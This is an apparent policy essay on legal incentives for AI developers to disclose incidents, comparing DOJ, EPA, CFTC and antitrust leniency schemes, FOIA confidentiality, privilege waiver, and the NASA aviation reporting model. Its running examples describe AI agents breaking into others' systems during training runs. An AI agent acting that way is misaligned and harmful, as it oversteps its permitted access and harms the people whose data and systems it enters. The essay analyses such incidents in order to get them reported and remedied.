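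Under the 2023 version of the policy, a company's disclosure did not count as voluntary if an employee had already threatened to go to the government. The Department changed this in August 2024, when it began paying whistleblowers. A company that receives an internal report from an employee can now earn a declination even if the employee has already gone to the Department, as long as the company reports to the Department as soon as reasonably practicable and within 120 days of receiving the employee's report.

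Suppose an engineer writes to the compliance department on March 1 and to prosecutors on March 5. The company has until June 29 at the latest to disclose. If it had the facts ready in April and waited until June, it could lose the declination, because the 2026 policy no longer gives every company the full 120 days. If the engineer wrote only to prosecutors, there is no internal report to start the 120-day period. The Department already knew, so the company can hope for the non-prosecution agreement at best. The exception is also tied to the whistleblower program, which might not cover a report about an AI incident.

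This rule gives companies a reason to make internal reporting easy, because if an employee goes to the compliance department first, the company has up to four months to earn the best outcome.

The 2025 text encouraged companies to report as early as possible, even before finishing an internal investigation, and put the burden of proving promptness on them. In practice the Department has been patient. Andrews and colleagues quote one of its officials, who said in 2023 that most companies that disclosed within about six months had met the promptness test. Albemarle, a chemicals company, failed the test because it disclosed about nine months after obtaining evidence of bribery.

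By that measure, the four weeks that OpenAI took to tell Services Australia about the Medicare breach would easily count as prompt. But the measure comes largely from bribery cases, where another month's delay often matters less than it does when a security hole is still open.

A company that reports early does so before it knows how bad the facts are, and its investigation may then uncover misconduct so widespread that it loses the declination. The 2026 policy reduces a different uncertainty by requiring prosecutors to try to decide whether the disclosure is eligible, and to tell the company, as soon as practicable. Davis Polk notes that companies often used to wait until the end of the investigation to find out.

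### What the credit is worth

The Sentencing Guidelines calculate a corporate fine in three steps. The base fine is the largest of the company's gain from the crime, the loss it caused intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and an amount from a table of offense levels. The company then gets a culpability score, which starts at five points and rises by three if, for example, the company has 200 or more employees and a senior manager took part in the crime. The score sets two multipliers, which are applied to the base fine to give the bottom and top of the fine range. A score of eight sets multipliers of 1.6 and 3.2, so a base fine of $20 million gives a range of $32 million to $64 million.

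A company that fully cooperates and accepts responsibility has its score reduced by two points. If it also reported promptly, before an investigation or disclosure was imminent, the reduction is five points instead of two. The Justice Department then applies its percentage reduction to the resulting fine range, so the same conduct lowers the fine twice. The table assumes a base fine of $20 million, an initial score of eight, and that prosecutors apply any reduction from the low end of the range.

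| What the company did | Score | Multipliers | Guidelines range | Fine after the Department's reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither reported nor cooperated | 8 | 1.6–3.2 | $32m–$64m | $32m–$64m (no reduction) |
| Did not report, but cooperated and remediated fully | 6 | 1.2–2.4 | $24m–$48m | $12m–$24m (0–50% off) |
| Reported in good faith but too late, then cooperated and remediated | 6 | 1.2–2.4 | $24m–$48m | $6m–$12m (50–75% off) |
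| Reported voluntarily, but an aggravating factor ruled out a declination | 3 | 0.6–1.2 | $12m–$24m | $3m–$6m (50–75% off) |
| Reported voluntarily, with no aggravating factor | 3 | 0.6–1.2 | $12m–$24m | None |

The last company still has to give up its profit from the crime, which is $20 million if the base fine equals that profit. The other companies would normally lose their profits too, on top of the fines in the table.

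Because the score already rewards good conduct, the headline percentages understate the credit. A company that gets 75 percent off pays $6 million or $3 million, which is 81 or 91 percent less than the $32 million minimum it would face with no credit. Those reductions are closer to the 78 and 88 percent discounts that the company in the earlier example needed.

The figures also show a weakness in the middle of the scale. The most a company may pay after reporting late is $12 million, which is also the least it may pay if it says nothing, gets caught and cooperates superbly. Under the 2025 version, the late reporter would have received a fixed 75 percent reduction and paid $6 million. By replacing the fixed figure with a range, the Department removed the guaranteed advantage of reporting late over staying silent.

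In practice, the silent company is unlikely to do so well. Andrews and colleagues found that under the 2023 version of the policy, companies in bribery cases that had not reported promptly and voluntarily never got the full 50 percent reduction, however much they cooperated. Albemarle got 45 percent after dismissing 11 employees, withholding bonuses from 16 and ending its use of sales agents. AAR, an aviation services company, also got 45 percent. It had reported before it knew that the government was aware of the matter, but foreign media had already covered irregularities and another source had alerted the Department. With the numbers in the table, a 45 percent reduction gives a fine of $13.2 million. Under the 2026 policy, a company in either one's position could expect a fine of $6 million to $12 million.

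The gap between a late report and a timely one is wider. With no aggravating factor, missing the deadline costs the company between $6 million and $12 million in fines. This gives a company that has just discovered a violation good reason to report quickly, but it does little to persuade one that has already waited eight months, which may decide that it has lost most of the benefit of reporting and stay silent in the hope that the violation isn't found.

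### Environmental, commodities and antitrust credit

Three other US schemes differ in how much they leave to published rules and how much to official judgment. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has used the current version of its Audit Policy since 2000. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives markets, published a matrix of discounts in February 2025. The Justice Department's Antitrust Division started its leniency program for cartels in 1978 and rebuilt it in 1993.

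| Scheme | Time limit | Best outcome | Next best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPA Audit Policy | 21 days after discovery | 100% off the punitive part of the penalty | 75% off that part |
| CFTC matrix | No fixed number of days | 55% off the penalty | Smaller percentages for lower grades |
| Antitrust leniency | Promptly after discovery, and before any other member of the cartel | No prosecution | No reserved reward; prosecutors may credit cooperation |

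The EPA sets nine conditions for crediting a company that discloses a violation. The company must discover the violation through an audit or a compliance system, and not through monitoring that the law already requires. It must report the violation in writing before the agency or a private plaintiff would have found it, and normally correct it within 60 days. It must also prevent a recurrence and cooperate with the agency. Repeat violations and violations that cause serious actual harm do not qualify.

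A company that meets every condition pays no punitive penalty. If it meets all of them except systematic discovery, because someone found the violation by chance, it pays a quarter of that penalty. Either way, the agency can still recover what the company saved by breaking the rule. Suppose the full punitive penalty is $1 million and the company saved $300,000. If the agency recovers those savings, the company pays $300,000 in total if an audit found the violation and $550,000 if an employee found it by chance.

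Under the EPA's approach, the $250,000 difference directly rewards a company for having looked for violations. This gives companies that would prefer not to know about violations a reason to look. The Justice Department has no fixed reward of this kind, although it considers a company's compliance program when it judges remediation.

The EPA's deadline is also much stricter. It runs from when anyone at the company has an objectively reasonable basis for believing that a violation may have occurred, even if the lawyers haven't finished their work. In the Medicare case, OpenAI waited at least 29 days, which is prompt by the Justice Department's usual standard but would be too long under the EPA's.

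CFTC staff grade a company's self-report on three levels, from none to exemplary, and its cooperation and remediation together on four. The CFTC's matrix gives a presumptive percentage reduction in the penalty for each combination of grades. A company that would otherwise pay $20 million would pay $9 million if it earned the top grade on both. The company can look up the reduction for each combination, but it cannot know beforehand which grades the staff will give it, and the Commission may depart from the presumptive percentage.

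Antitrust leniency offers the largest reward but is the hardest to qualify for. The first member of a cartel to qualify escapes prosecution for the offense if it admits the crime, cooperates and tries to compensate victims. A member that applies even a day later does not qualify, however good its evidence. Since 2022, the first member must also have reported the violation promptly after discovering it.

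A company in this race risks losing to a competitor if it finishes its investigation before calling the Division. The Division therefore offers a marker, which holds the company's place in line for a limited time, often 30 days at first. To get one, a lawyer reports having found some evidence of a criminal antitrust violation, describes the violation in general terms and identifies the industry. The company then has until the marker expires to complete its application. A company that does not yet understand what happened learns at once whether it is first, and a competitor cannot overtake it while it checks the facts.

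### Predictable and discretionary rewards

The EPA's percentages make its scheme the most predictable of the four. The antitrust reward is equally definite, but only for a company that knows it is first. The CFTC fixes the credit for each grade but leaves open how it will assign the grades. The Justice Department now comes close to promising a declination, gives a range for the middle outcome, and leaves the remaining cases largely open.

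Predictability matters because a company that doubts it will get the credit needs a larger offer before it will disclose. The Justice Department has accepted much of this argument over the past decade. In 2016, a company that met the conditions was only eligible for a declination. By 2023, such a company had a presumption in its favor, and under the policy since 2025, prosecutors "will decline to prosecute". Fixed percentages work especially well for the EPA because it handles many similar violations, such as missed filings and permit breaches, and can decide in advance what a typical one is worth.

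A fixed discount rewards a company that does the minimum as much as one that gives investigators everything they need. It is also too generous to companies that the authority would have caught anyway, as Kaplow and Shavell's argument for matching leniency to the evidence implies. Prosecutors with discretion can correct for both problems. Under the 2025 text, a company started with no cooperation credit and earned it step by step. Paul, Weiss expects discounts within the new range of 50 to 75 percent to depend on the quality of cooperation and remediation, and expects companies to have room to argue for a particular figure. Being able to argue for a figure favors companies with experienced lawyers.

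Prosecutors' use of discretion becomes easier to predict as they decide more cases. The 2026 policy requires them to explain in each settlement why the company received its amount of credit, so later companies can compare their conduct with earlier cases. A bribery lawyer can already do this with Albemarle, AAR and General Cable. A lawyer for an AI developer has no comparable cases showing what "reasonably prompt" means when an agent has broken into someone else's system, or how much harm makes such an event aggravating. Until prosecutors have decided such cases, published time limits and percentages would be more useful to an AI developer than to a company in a field with a long record.

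## What confidentiality protects and where it ends

A developer that asks an agency to keep a disclosure confidential may want any of three protections. The first is secrecy from the public. The second is a use limit, a rule that bars the agency from using the information against the developer. The third is protection from private litigants, so that people who sue the developer cannot get hold of what it told the agency. An agency that promises secrecy can still prosecute the developer over what it reads, and it usually cannot stop a court from ordering the developer to give the same papers to a plaintiff.

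| Promise | Whom it binds | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy from the public | The agency that received the information | A public-records request that no exemption covers, a court order, publication by a parliament, a leak |
| Use limit | The authority that agreed to it | The same evidence from an independent source, or another authority that never agreed |
| Protection from private litigants | Courts that hear damages claims | In most US courts, the company's own decision to show the document to the government |

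Suppose an AI developer's agent breaks into a delivery company's customer database during a training run. The developer's servers log every command the agent sends. The developer's lawyers interview the engineers and write a memo on what went wrong, and the developer then sends an incident report to a federal agency. The law treats the logs, the memo and the report differently.

### Secrecy from the public

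Anyone can ask a US federal agency for its records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), and the agency must release them unless an exemption applies. The most important exemption for company disclosures is Exemption 4. The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* explains that it covers trade secrets and any confidential or legally privileged commercial or financial information that a company or other outsider has given the agency. Congress did not define "confidential", and under a test dating from 1974, courts asked whether release would cause the company substantial competitive harm.

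The Supreme Court rejected that test in 2019, after a newspaper requested data on the food-stamp payments that individual grocery stores had received. According to the Department of Justice's case summary, *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media*, information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The stores met both conditions, so the Court did not decide whether information given without such an assurance is also confidential.

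The Department of Justice's *Step-by-Step Guide for Determining if Commercial or Financial Information Obtained from a Person Is Confidential* explains how officials decide whether a company's information is confidential under Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act. They first ask whether the company customarily keeps the information private. If it does not, the exemption is unavailable. If it does, and the government expressly or implicitly promised confidentiality, the information is confidential. Mondaq's *Department of Justice Issues New Guidance on Exemption 4* describes the step that applies without such a promise: the company can still rely on the exemption unless there were signs at the time of submission that the government would publish the information.

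An agency can largely determine whether a disclosure is treated as confidential by what it tells companies beforehand. Inside Government Contracts' *DOJ Issues New Guidance for Treatment of Confidential Information* (2019) notes that an explicit notice can promise confidentiality or warn that the agency will not provide it. Without a notice, officials can infer a promise from how the government has treated similar information. A new program, such as the October 2026 invitation to share AI incidents with NIST and the NSA, has little such history, so a developer would want the promise in writing.

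A developer that regularly publishes incident reports will struggle to show that it customarily keeps such information private. It would have a better claim to confidentiality for details it always leaves out, such as the exact commands its agent used.

Three of the nine justices would have protected information only if releasing it would also cause genuine harm to the owner's economic or business interests. Justice Breyer wrote for them that embarrassment alone should not justify secrecy. Under his test, the public could probably read a report that merely made a developer look careless, whereas the majority's test could keep it secret. Justice Gorsuch replied for the majority that companies may need assurances of privacy before they will give the government information it depends on.

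The exemption allows an agency to withhold a record but does not by itself require it to. The newspaper argued that a win would not help the stores because the government could release the data anyway. The Court disagreed because the government had said unequivocally that it would not release the data. The exemption also applies only to FOIA requests, and documents can become public in other ways. For example, an Australian minister made the correspondence about the Medicare breach public by tabling it in parliament.

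### Limits on how the authority uses a disclosure

In 2002, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Justice Department were investigating Qwest, a US telecommunications company. Under written confidentiality agreements, Qwest gave them more than 220,000 pages of documents that it could have withheld as legally privileged. According to Judge Murphy's 2006 opinion in *In re Qwest Communications International*, both agencies promised not to show the documents to third parties unless the law required it or disclosure would further their duties. The Justice Department could also share them with other agencies and make "direct or derivative use" of them in any proceeding.

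Direct use would include reading the developer's incident report aloud in court. Derivative use means using the report to find other evidence, for example by demanding the server logs it mentions. Prosecutors barred only from direct use could still read the report, collect the logs, question the engineers and build the whole case on what they found. Barring derivative use as well protects the company much more, and witnesses in criminal cases can get this protection through use immunity. It also puts a greater burden on the authority, which may have to prove that its evidence came from another source.

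Qwest's documents turned up in a criminal trial, in the evidence that prosecutors gave defendants in three criminal proceedings, and as exhibits when the SEC questioned witnesses. The Justice Department had no duty to store the documents separately or record how it used them, and it had not tried to find out which ones had reached outsiders. A developer with the same agreement as Qwest could find its report in evidence at its own trial, even though the agency had broken no promise.

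A use limit also binds only the authority that accepts it. Murphy describes a 1982 case in which a grand jury sought documents that a company had already made available to the SEC. The federal appeals court in Washington said that an agency could expressly agree to limit what it passed to other agencies, but that courts should not assume it had. The problem is worse across borders. The Wallenstein Law Group's *Voluntary Disclosure Programs, By US Agency (And Their Delightful Contradictions)* (2025) warns that a voluntary disclosure in the United States could amount to an admission of guilt in countries that offer no leniency. An agent can break into computers in several countries in one run, so a developer would need a promise from each country's authorities, or at least a commitment from the first authority not to pass the report on.

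### Privileged documents and private lawsuits

US law protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer about legal advice (attorney-client privilege) and, less absolutely, material that lawyers prepare for litigation (work product). The developer's memo would probably qualify for one or both protections. A company normally loses the privilege if it voluntarily shows a document to an outsider. Under a theory called selective waiver, a company that shows a document to the government loses the privilege only against the government and can still withhold the document from private plaintiffs.

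The federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit accepted this theory in *Diversified Industries v. Meredith* (1978). Diversified had given the SEC a memo and a report by its lawyers during a nonpublic investigation, and the court held in a single paragraph that the company had made only a limited waiver. The judges feared that companies might otherwise stop hiring outside lawyers to investigate their own conduct. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Court Rejects Selective Waiver Doctrine for Privileged Materials* (2012), ten other federal appeals courts have since rejected the theory.

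Qwest's case shows why. Investors suing the company over many of the matters under federal investigation asked for the 220,000 pages. The trial court ordered Qwest to hand them over, after removing its lawyers' own opinions, and the Tenth Circuit upheld the order. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision in November 2006, according to *The Supreme Court Declines to Review Qwest on "Selective Waiver"* (McGrath and Cross, 2006).

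Murphy reasoned that the privilege exists so that clients will speak openly to their lawyers, and that letting a company share documents with prosecutors without losing the privilege does not serve that purpose. It might even discourage openness, since employees may tell the lawyers less if they know their employer can pass on their words with little consequence. The company could also choose which of its opponents saw its documents. Qwest's agreements did not help because they left the agencies so free to share the documents that nobody knew which ones had stayed private.

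In 2012 the Ninth Circuit rejected the theory even for a crime victim. Marc Toberoff, a film producer and lawyer, was helping the heirs of Superman's creators in a dispute with DC Comics. A lawyer who had worked for him took documents from his files and sent them to DC Comics. Toberoff later asked federal prosecutors to investigate and gave them the documents in exchange for a letter promising not to share them outside government unless a law or court order required it. Judge O'Scannlain (2012), in *In re Pacific Pictures*, held that Toberoff had still lost the privilege, because a promise made years after the legal advice could not have encouraged anyone to speak openly when asking for it. O'Scannlain added that Congress had declined to create a general protection for privileged documents given to the government, and that the courts should not create one themselves.

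The best argument for selective waiver comes from Judge Boggs's dissent in a 2002 Sixth Circuit case. He wrote that if companies fear private lawsuits, they will keep privileged documents from the government as well, which will hurt the government without helping plaintiffs. Murphy answered that Qwest had disclosed its documents even though investors were already suing it and nearly every appeals court had rejected selective waiver. He saw no evidence that companies would stop cooperating.

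Qwest was already under investigation when it cooperated, so it had much less to gain from silence than a developer that nobody suspects. Its willingness to cooperate is therefore weak evidence of what such a developer would do.

Such a developer can avoid part of the problem by disclosing the facts but withholding the memo. The Justice Department's policy allows this, and an engineer can explain what the agent did without repeating the lawyers' views. But the privilege would not normally cover the developer's report to the agency, so a plaintiff in a US court could ask for that instead.

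### The statement and the facts in it

Under the European Union's *Directive 2014/104/EU* (2014), national courts cannot order anyone to give a damages claimant a leniency statement, in which a cartel member confesses to the competition authority. Without this rule, claimants could use a company's confession as evidence against it, but would have no such statement from members that had kept quiet.

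The protection covers the confession but not the underlying evidence, which remains available to claimants. *Subject Matter, Scope and Definitions*, the directive's opening chapter, defines a leniency statement as a voluntary oral or written account of what a company or person knows about a cartel and their role in it, drawn up specifically for a competition authority to obtain immunity or a smaller fine. The definition excludes "pre-existing information", evidence that exists regardless of the authority's proceedings. An email in which two managers agree on prices therefore remains available to claimants, even if the company attaches a copy to its leniency statement.

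The directive is also meant to help victims. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2026) explains that it reaffirms their right to full compensation and extends that right to some violations of national competition law. According to a note by the Council of the European Union (2014) on the negotiated text, a company could not resist disclosure merely to avoid a damages claim, but claimants could not go on "fishing expeditions", broad searches for material that was unlikely to be relevant.

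An AI incident would fall outside this directive unless it also broke competition law. But a legislature could make the same distinction for developers. The table applies each set of rules to the three documents in the example, assuming the developer gives the agency copies of them all.

| Document | FOIA request to the agency | Damages claim in most US courts | Damages claim under a rule like the EU's |
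|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report written for the agency | The agency may withhold it if it is confidential | The plaintiff can generally obtain it | The court cannot order its disclosure |
| Lawyers' memo | The agency may withhold it if it is confidential | The plaintiff can generally obtain it, because sharing it waived the privilege | The rule does not cover it, though legal privilege might |
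| Server logs | The agency may withhold its copy if it is confidential | The plaintiff can obtain them from the developer if they are relevant | The court can order the developer to produce them |

The logs of the agent's commands existed before the developer decided to disclose anything, so under the EU approach the delivery company could use them to prove that the agent entered its database and copied customer records. It could not use the developer's admission in the report that an engineer had noticed the weakness in March and left it for later. If the engineer had also mentioned the weakness in an internal message in March, the delivery company could ask for that message.

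However, the delivery company can ask for the logs only if it knows that it has a claim and against whom. If the agent left no recognizable trace, keeping the report secret may in practice keep the logs secret too. The developer then gains the most from confidentiality when the victim has no other way to find out. If the developer deletes the logs on its normal schedule, the claimant can obtain neither the statement nor the facts, and the protection becomes much broader than the legislature intended. A rule that shields statements therefore also needs to require developers to preserve the records behind them.

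### Damages claims and the decision to confess

Protecting the statement does not remove the fear of damages claims. European Commission staff wrote in a policy brief (2015) that the directive made it "a lot easier" for victims to claim compensation, and EU countries had until December 27, 2016 to put it into national law. After that date, a cartel member considering a leniency application had better protection for its confession but could also expect more claims.

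Under the reporting inequality, larger claims could sharply reduce applications. The cartel in the earlier example faces a $100 million fine and a 60 percent chance of exposure. If a member that reports bears the full follow-on losses, immunity from the fine is enough to make it report as long as those losses are no more than $150 million. At $160 million, it is better off not reporting. Once both members realize this, neither expects the other to report, and the chance of exposure falls to the authority's own 20 percent chance of finding the cartel. Immunity is then enough only for losses of up to $25 million, so claims could fall back to $100 million without members starting to report again.

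Damages claims can discourage a cartel member from reporting, but protecting its confession can prevent this. If that protection spares the member half of the losses from follow-on claims, immunity is enough to make reporting worthwhile however large the claims are, provided that each member still sees a 60 percent chance of exposure. Much smaller claims would discourage a developer that has no partner who might report it.

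A fall in EU leniency applications after 2016 would fit this account, but it would fit others too. If leniency had deterred companies from forming cartels, as Miller's model predicts for a successful program, fewer members would be left to confess. If competition authorities opened fewer investigations of their own, members would have less reason to fear detection. And a company that sells worldwide may worry more about claims in the United States than about the directive. It would be more informative to compare cartels that overcharged a few large companies, which can afford to sue, with cartels that overcharged many consumers by small amounts. If damages were the main reason, applications should have fallen more among the cartels that overcharged large companies.

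### Secrecy and the people who need a warning

The delivery company in the example needs to know about the break-in. If the agency keeps the report to itself, the company may leave the weakness open for someone else to exploit, and its customers won't know to watch for fraud. If OpenAI had reported the Medicare breach only to a US agency bound to secrecy, the vulnerable portal might have stayed online.

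Other developers also lose out when a disclosure stays confidential. They may use the same kind of training environment with the same gap in its controls, and they cannot fix a problem they have not heard about.

Secrecy also makes it difficult for the public to judge the authority. When an agency forgives a serious failure in private, the public cannot easily tell whether it made a sensible bargain or was too close to the company. In his opinion on the grocery data, Breyer similarly saw public-records law as a way to examine dealings between government and business, which would be of little use if the two could agree to keep those dealings secret. The Medicare papers, by contrast, let Australians judge how seriously Services Australia had taken the breach.

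An authority can meet the first of these objections by making notice to the people affected a condition of credit. The notice can be limited to what they need to protect themselves, such as when the agent entered, what it copied and how to close the gap, and can leave out the developer's analysis of its own mistakes. The people notified may sue, so the developer may need a larger discount on its fine before it will report. Suppose it faces a $100 million fine, a 20 percent chance of detection and $100 million of follow-on losses, of which $30 million would be claims by the people affected and $70 million would be lost customers. With full confidentiality, a 60 percent discount on the fine is enough to make it report. If it has to notify the people affected and they bring all their claims, it needs a 90 percent discount.

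The agency could give the public the remaining details later by publishing the report once the developer and the victim have fixed the weakness, or after a fixed period if they have not. In the example, a developer granted a full waiver could lose only another $10 million from publication before staying silent became the better choice, so the delay would have to prevent most of the $70 million loss from departing customers. It might do so if customers forgive an old failure that the developer has repaired, but a developer that expects a scandal whenever the report comes out will stay silent.

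An anonymized summary harms the developer less, and it can give other companies most of what they need. Aviation's reporting system shares lessons this way, and METR's public list of AI incidents includes two that companies shared anonymously. But there are only a few frontier developers, and describing an unusual incident in enough detail to be useful may also identify the company. Anthropic did not name the affected agencies in its October 2026 report, yet press reports soon named the State Department. The public also cannot tell from an anonymized summary whether an agency treated a particular company too leniently. To judge that, it needs the company's name, the facts and the credit the company received, even if they come a year late.

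Getting developers to notify victims is harder when the incident carries no fine. In the example, notifying victims brings the developer 30 percent of the follow-on losses. That is more than it can expect to lose by staying silent with a 20 percent chance of detection, so it would stay silent. If a legislature required developers to notify victims and set a fine for failing to do so, the authority could reduce that fine for a developer that came forward late.

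## Reviewers kept apart from the investigation

When Qwest gave its documents to the Justice Department, nobody there was responsible for keeping them separate from other files. An authority can keep a disclosure from spreading by using a separate reviewer, a person or body that receives or assesses the disclosure but takes no part in investigating the company that made it.

Authorities separate reviewers from investigators in three ways. Some send the report to a body that does not enforce the rules, so the enforcer never learns who wrote it. Others let investigators read the report but have someone else decide how much credit it earns. In criminal searches, officials from outside the case may remove legally protected material before the investigators see the rest.

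### Reports that the enforcer never sees

An airline crash in 1974 revealed that people in US aviation were not sharing safety information, according to *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from the pilots' association AOPA. The next year the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, invited pilots, controllers, mechanics and others to report hazards voluntarily. Less than four months later it handed the reports over to NASA, which does not discipline pilots. The FAA expected to get more information if NASA guaranteed anonymity, according to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). The FAA pays for the system and NASA runs it.

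Suppose a pilot accidentally climbs above her assigned altitude. Her report goes through these steps:

1. The pilot sends NASA a written account, with her name and contact details on an identification strip.
2. NASA staff check whether the account describes a crime or an accident. They send crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board and the FAA, with the names left in.
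3. For any other report, NASA can use the strip to contact the pilot with questions. It then stamps the strip with the time and returns it to her without keeping a copy.
4. NASA deletes everything that might identify the pilot or anyone else she named. It passes urgent warnings to the FAA after removing the names, and publishes periodic findings for everyone in aviation.

The FAA promises not to ask NASA for the reports. A federal regulation also bars the FAA from using a report, "or information derived therefrom", in any enforcement action, except for accidents and crimes. The ban covers derivative use, which Qwest's agreement with the Justice Department expressly permitted. NASA also returns the strip, so it no longer has the pilot's name and cannot leak it or hand it over under pressure. According to the FAA, NASA has never breached the system's confidentiality.

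The FAA may still hear about the climb from someone else, such as an air traffic controller. It can then find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her license if she meets four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that she lacks the qualifications or competence to fly.
- The FAA has not found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
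- She proves that she sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when she knew or should have known about it.

The stamped strip is her proof. Her copilot cannot rely on it, because only the person named on the strip gets the waiver (Gilbert, 2007, *NASA Clarifies Its Aviation Safety Reporting System*). NASA also wants separate reports because several accounts of one event give it a fuller picture.

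A pilot who reports a trivial slip gets the same waiver as one who reports a dangerous runway layout. The FAA cannot connect a report to the pilot who filed it, so it cannot base the waiver on the report's contents. It treats the filing itself as a sign of a "constructive attitude".

This makes filing an easy decision. If a suspension would cost the pilot $20,000 and the FAA has a 20 percent chance of learning about the violation from someone else, saying nothing costs her $4,000 on average. Filing takes a little time and does not raise the chance that the FAA will catch her. AOPA notes that pilots often file to get the waiver. A company that reports to a prosecutor, by contrast, gives up its chance of escaping notice.

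If every report earned equal credit, a company could send a vague account of a serious failure and claim full protection. The FAA limits this risk by excluding deliberate violations, crimes and accidents. After the FAA finds a pilot in violation, she also cannot get another waiver for five years, even if a waiver spared her the penalty for that violation. With similar exclusions, a scheme for AI developers would leave out the worst incidents but could still cover many near misses.

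### Committees that decide on credit

If credit depends on how useful the information was, someone has to judge that. US federal prosecutors make this judgment about defendants who help them investigate other people. Under section 5K1.1 of the Sentencing Guidelines, a judge can go below the normal sentencing range for "substantial assistance", but only if the prosecution asks. *Substantial Assistance* (Maxfield and Kramer, 1998) counted roughly 7,500 such reductions a year in the mid-1990s, covering 19 percent of federal convictions. It also found that neither the Guidelines nor the Justice Department had defined what made assistance substantial.

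Some offices leave the decision to a supervisor and others to a committee. In a 1995 survey answered by 89 of the 94 US Attorneys' offices, 23.6 percent had a committee, often made up of division chiefs, unit leaders and the US Attorney. A committee can compare cooperators across cases, which is difficult for a prosecutor who knows only one case. But when Maxfield and Kramer checked the offices' stated policies against a random sample of cases, only 41.2 percent of the offices with a committee policy had followed it consistently. The samples were small and Maxfield and Kramer called the study exploratory, so the figure is a sign of lax practice but not a reliable measure of it.

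*United States v. Harpaul* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York, 1998) describes a committee overruling prosecutors who wanted to give two defendants credit for cooperating. Chandradutt and Sewdutt Harpaul, co-owners of several Sizzler restaurants, pleaded guilty to tax evasion, mail fraud and conspiracy under agreements to cooperate. By their account, they then wore hidden recorders in an investigation of a car dealership suspected of under-reporting its cash sales. A postal inspector on the case called their cooperation outstanding. The two assigned prosecutors recommended credit to a supervisor, wrote a memo to the committee and repeated their view when the committee met again.

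The committee refused. It reasoned that the operation had led to no arrest, charge or new target, and had not advanced any investigation.

Judge Spatt found this explanation insufficient. One of the prosecutors had told him that the Harpauls' help produced information that the dealer was obeying the law, and Spatt wrote that clearing an innocent person is also part of a prosecutor's job. The Harpauls also said that earlier attempts to catch the dealer had failed. If so, the office knew when it signed the agreements that their help might lead nowhere, and it could not hold the lack of results against them. But Spatt did not order the credit, because the agreements left the evaluation to the office and he could ask only whether it had acted in good faith. He reserved his decision and told the office to submit further details under seal, including the prosecutors' memo and how the office had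 treated similar cooperators.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) also assigns staff to value information, in this case from whistleblowers. According to National Law Review, a whistleblower who voluntarily gives the SEC original information that leads to successful enforcement can receive 10 to 30 percent of the money recovered. Under SEC rules, the director of enforcement designates Claims Review Staff. Once the case and any appeals are over, they evaluate the claim and issue a preliminary determination. The whistleblower can comment on it before it goes to the commissioners for a final decision. Since 2020, according to National Law Review, commissioners have also been able to review the draft determination.

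These reviewers are less independent than the procedure suggests. The head of the investigators chooses them, and they may rely on sworn declarations from the staff who worked on the case, according to Zuckerman Law's *What happens after I apply for an SEC whistleblower award?*. If an investigator writes that a tip was useless, the reviewers need other evidence to conclude that it helped.

### Filter teams

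Investigators who search a company's offices may pick up letters between the company and its lawyers, which they have no right to read. The Justice Department typically gives the seized material to a filter team, as Morrison Foerster's *Search Warrants Involving Privileged Materials* (2021) explains. The team's prosecutors and agents, who are not working on the investigation, take out the privileged documents and pass the rest to the investigators.

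In June 2019, federal agents searched a Baltimore law firm and seized privileged material. A magistrate judge had approved a filter team without hearing from the firm. The firm asked a district court to stop the team's review, but the court refused. According to Washington Legal Foundation's *Fourth Circuit Limits DOJ's Use of Filter Teams* (2019), the district court reasoned that the team would work under the court's direction and could be neutral, and that government lawyers rarely breach their ethical duties.

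The Fourth Circuit (2019) reversed that decision. Georgetown Law's *In re Search Warrant Issued June 13, 2019* summarizes the court's three main objections. Deciding which documents are privileged is a judge's job, and the magistrate had given it to the executive branch. The magistrate had also approved the team before the search, having heard only from the government. Finally, letting government agents read the files undermined the firm's relationship with its clients. The court wanted the magistrate judge, or a special master appointed by the court, to review the documents instead.

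Other courts have been more tolerant. Judges had been approving filter teams for about 30 years by the time of the Baltimore decision, according to *Who Should Guard the Attorney-client Privilege*, though they disagreed about what safeguards a team needs. Jenner & Block's *The Role Government Filter Teams Play in Criminal Investigations* adds that some courts have found special masters impractical when the documents are too numerous or access to them is restricted. Both problems could arise with an AI developer's records, which may include millions of transcripts and security details that few outsiders are allowed to see.

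A developer that volunteers information is in a better position than the Baltimore firm. It can remove its lawyers' memo before it sends anything and negotiate who will read the rest. It would still need a filter if it had agreed on a limit on how its report could be used, because investigators who have read the report cannot easily prove that their later evidence came from elsewhere. Determination officers at Japan's competition authority do related work. The Fourth Circuit's concern about neutrality also applies, because a filter team that wrongly releases a document helps its own colleagues.

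The arrangements differ in how far the reviewers are from the investigators:

| Arrangement | Who does the work | What still connects them to the investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation reporting system | NASA staff | The FAA pays for the system |
| Credit committee | Senior prosecutors | They work in the same office and share its interest in convictions |
| SEC claims review | Staff designated by the director of enforcement | They answer to the same director and may rely on investigators' declarations |
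| Filter team | Prosecutors and agents from outside the case | They work for the same department |
| Special master | A person appointed by the court | No stake in the outcome |

### Whether investigators misjudge information

People who favor separate reviewers may argue that investigators give too little credit for facts they already suspected. For example, if a company discloses that its agent entered a hospital's network, investigators might reply that they were about to find out. This could easily happen, because people who have learned a fact tend to overestimate how close they were to discovering it themselves.

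The SEC's decisions on whistleblower claims depend heavily on what investigators already had. In one case, the reviewers recommended rejecting a claim because the agency had opened its investigation on the basis of other sources. In another, the SEC (2026) rejected a claim because the investigative staff had not used the whistleblower's information and it had not advanced the investigation. Both decisions may be correct, and they fit Kaplow and Shavell's argument for matching credit to the evidence. They would be mistaken only if investigators had exaggerated what they knew, and separate reviewers cannot detect this if they rely on the investigators' own account.

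A better safeguard is a dated record of what investigators knew before they read the disclosure. In the Harpaul case, Spatt similarly ordered the office to describe the investigation before and after the defendants helped. By then the office was defending its refusal, so a record made at the time would have been more reliable.

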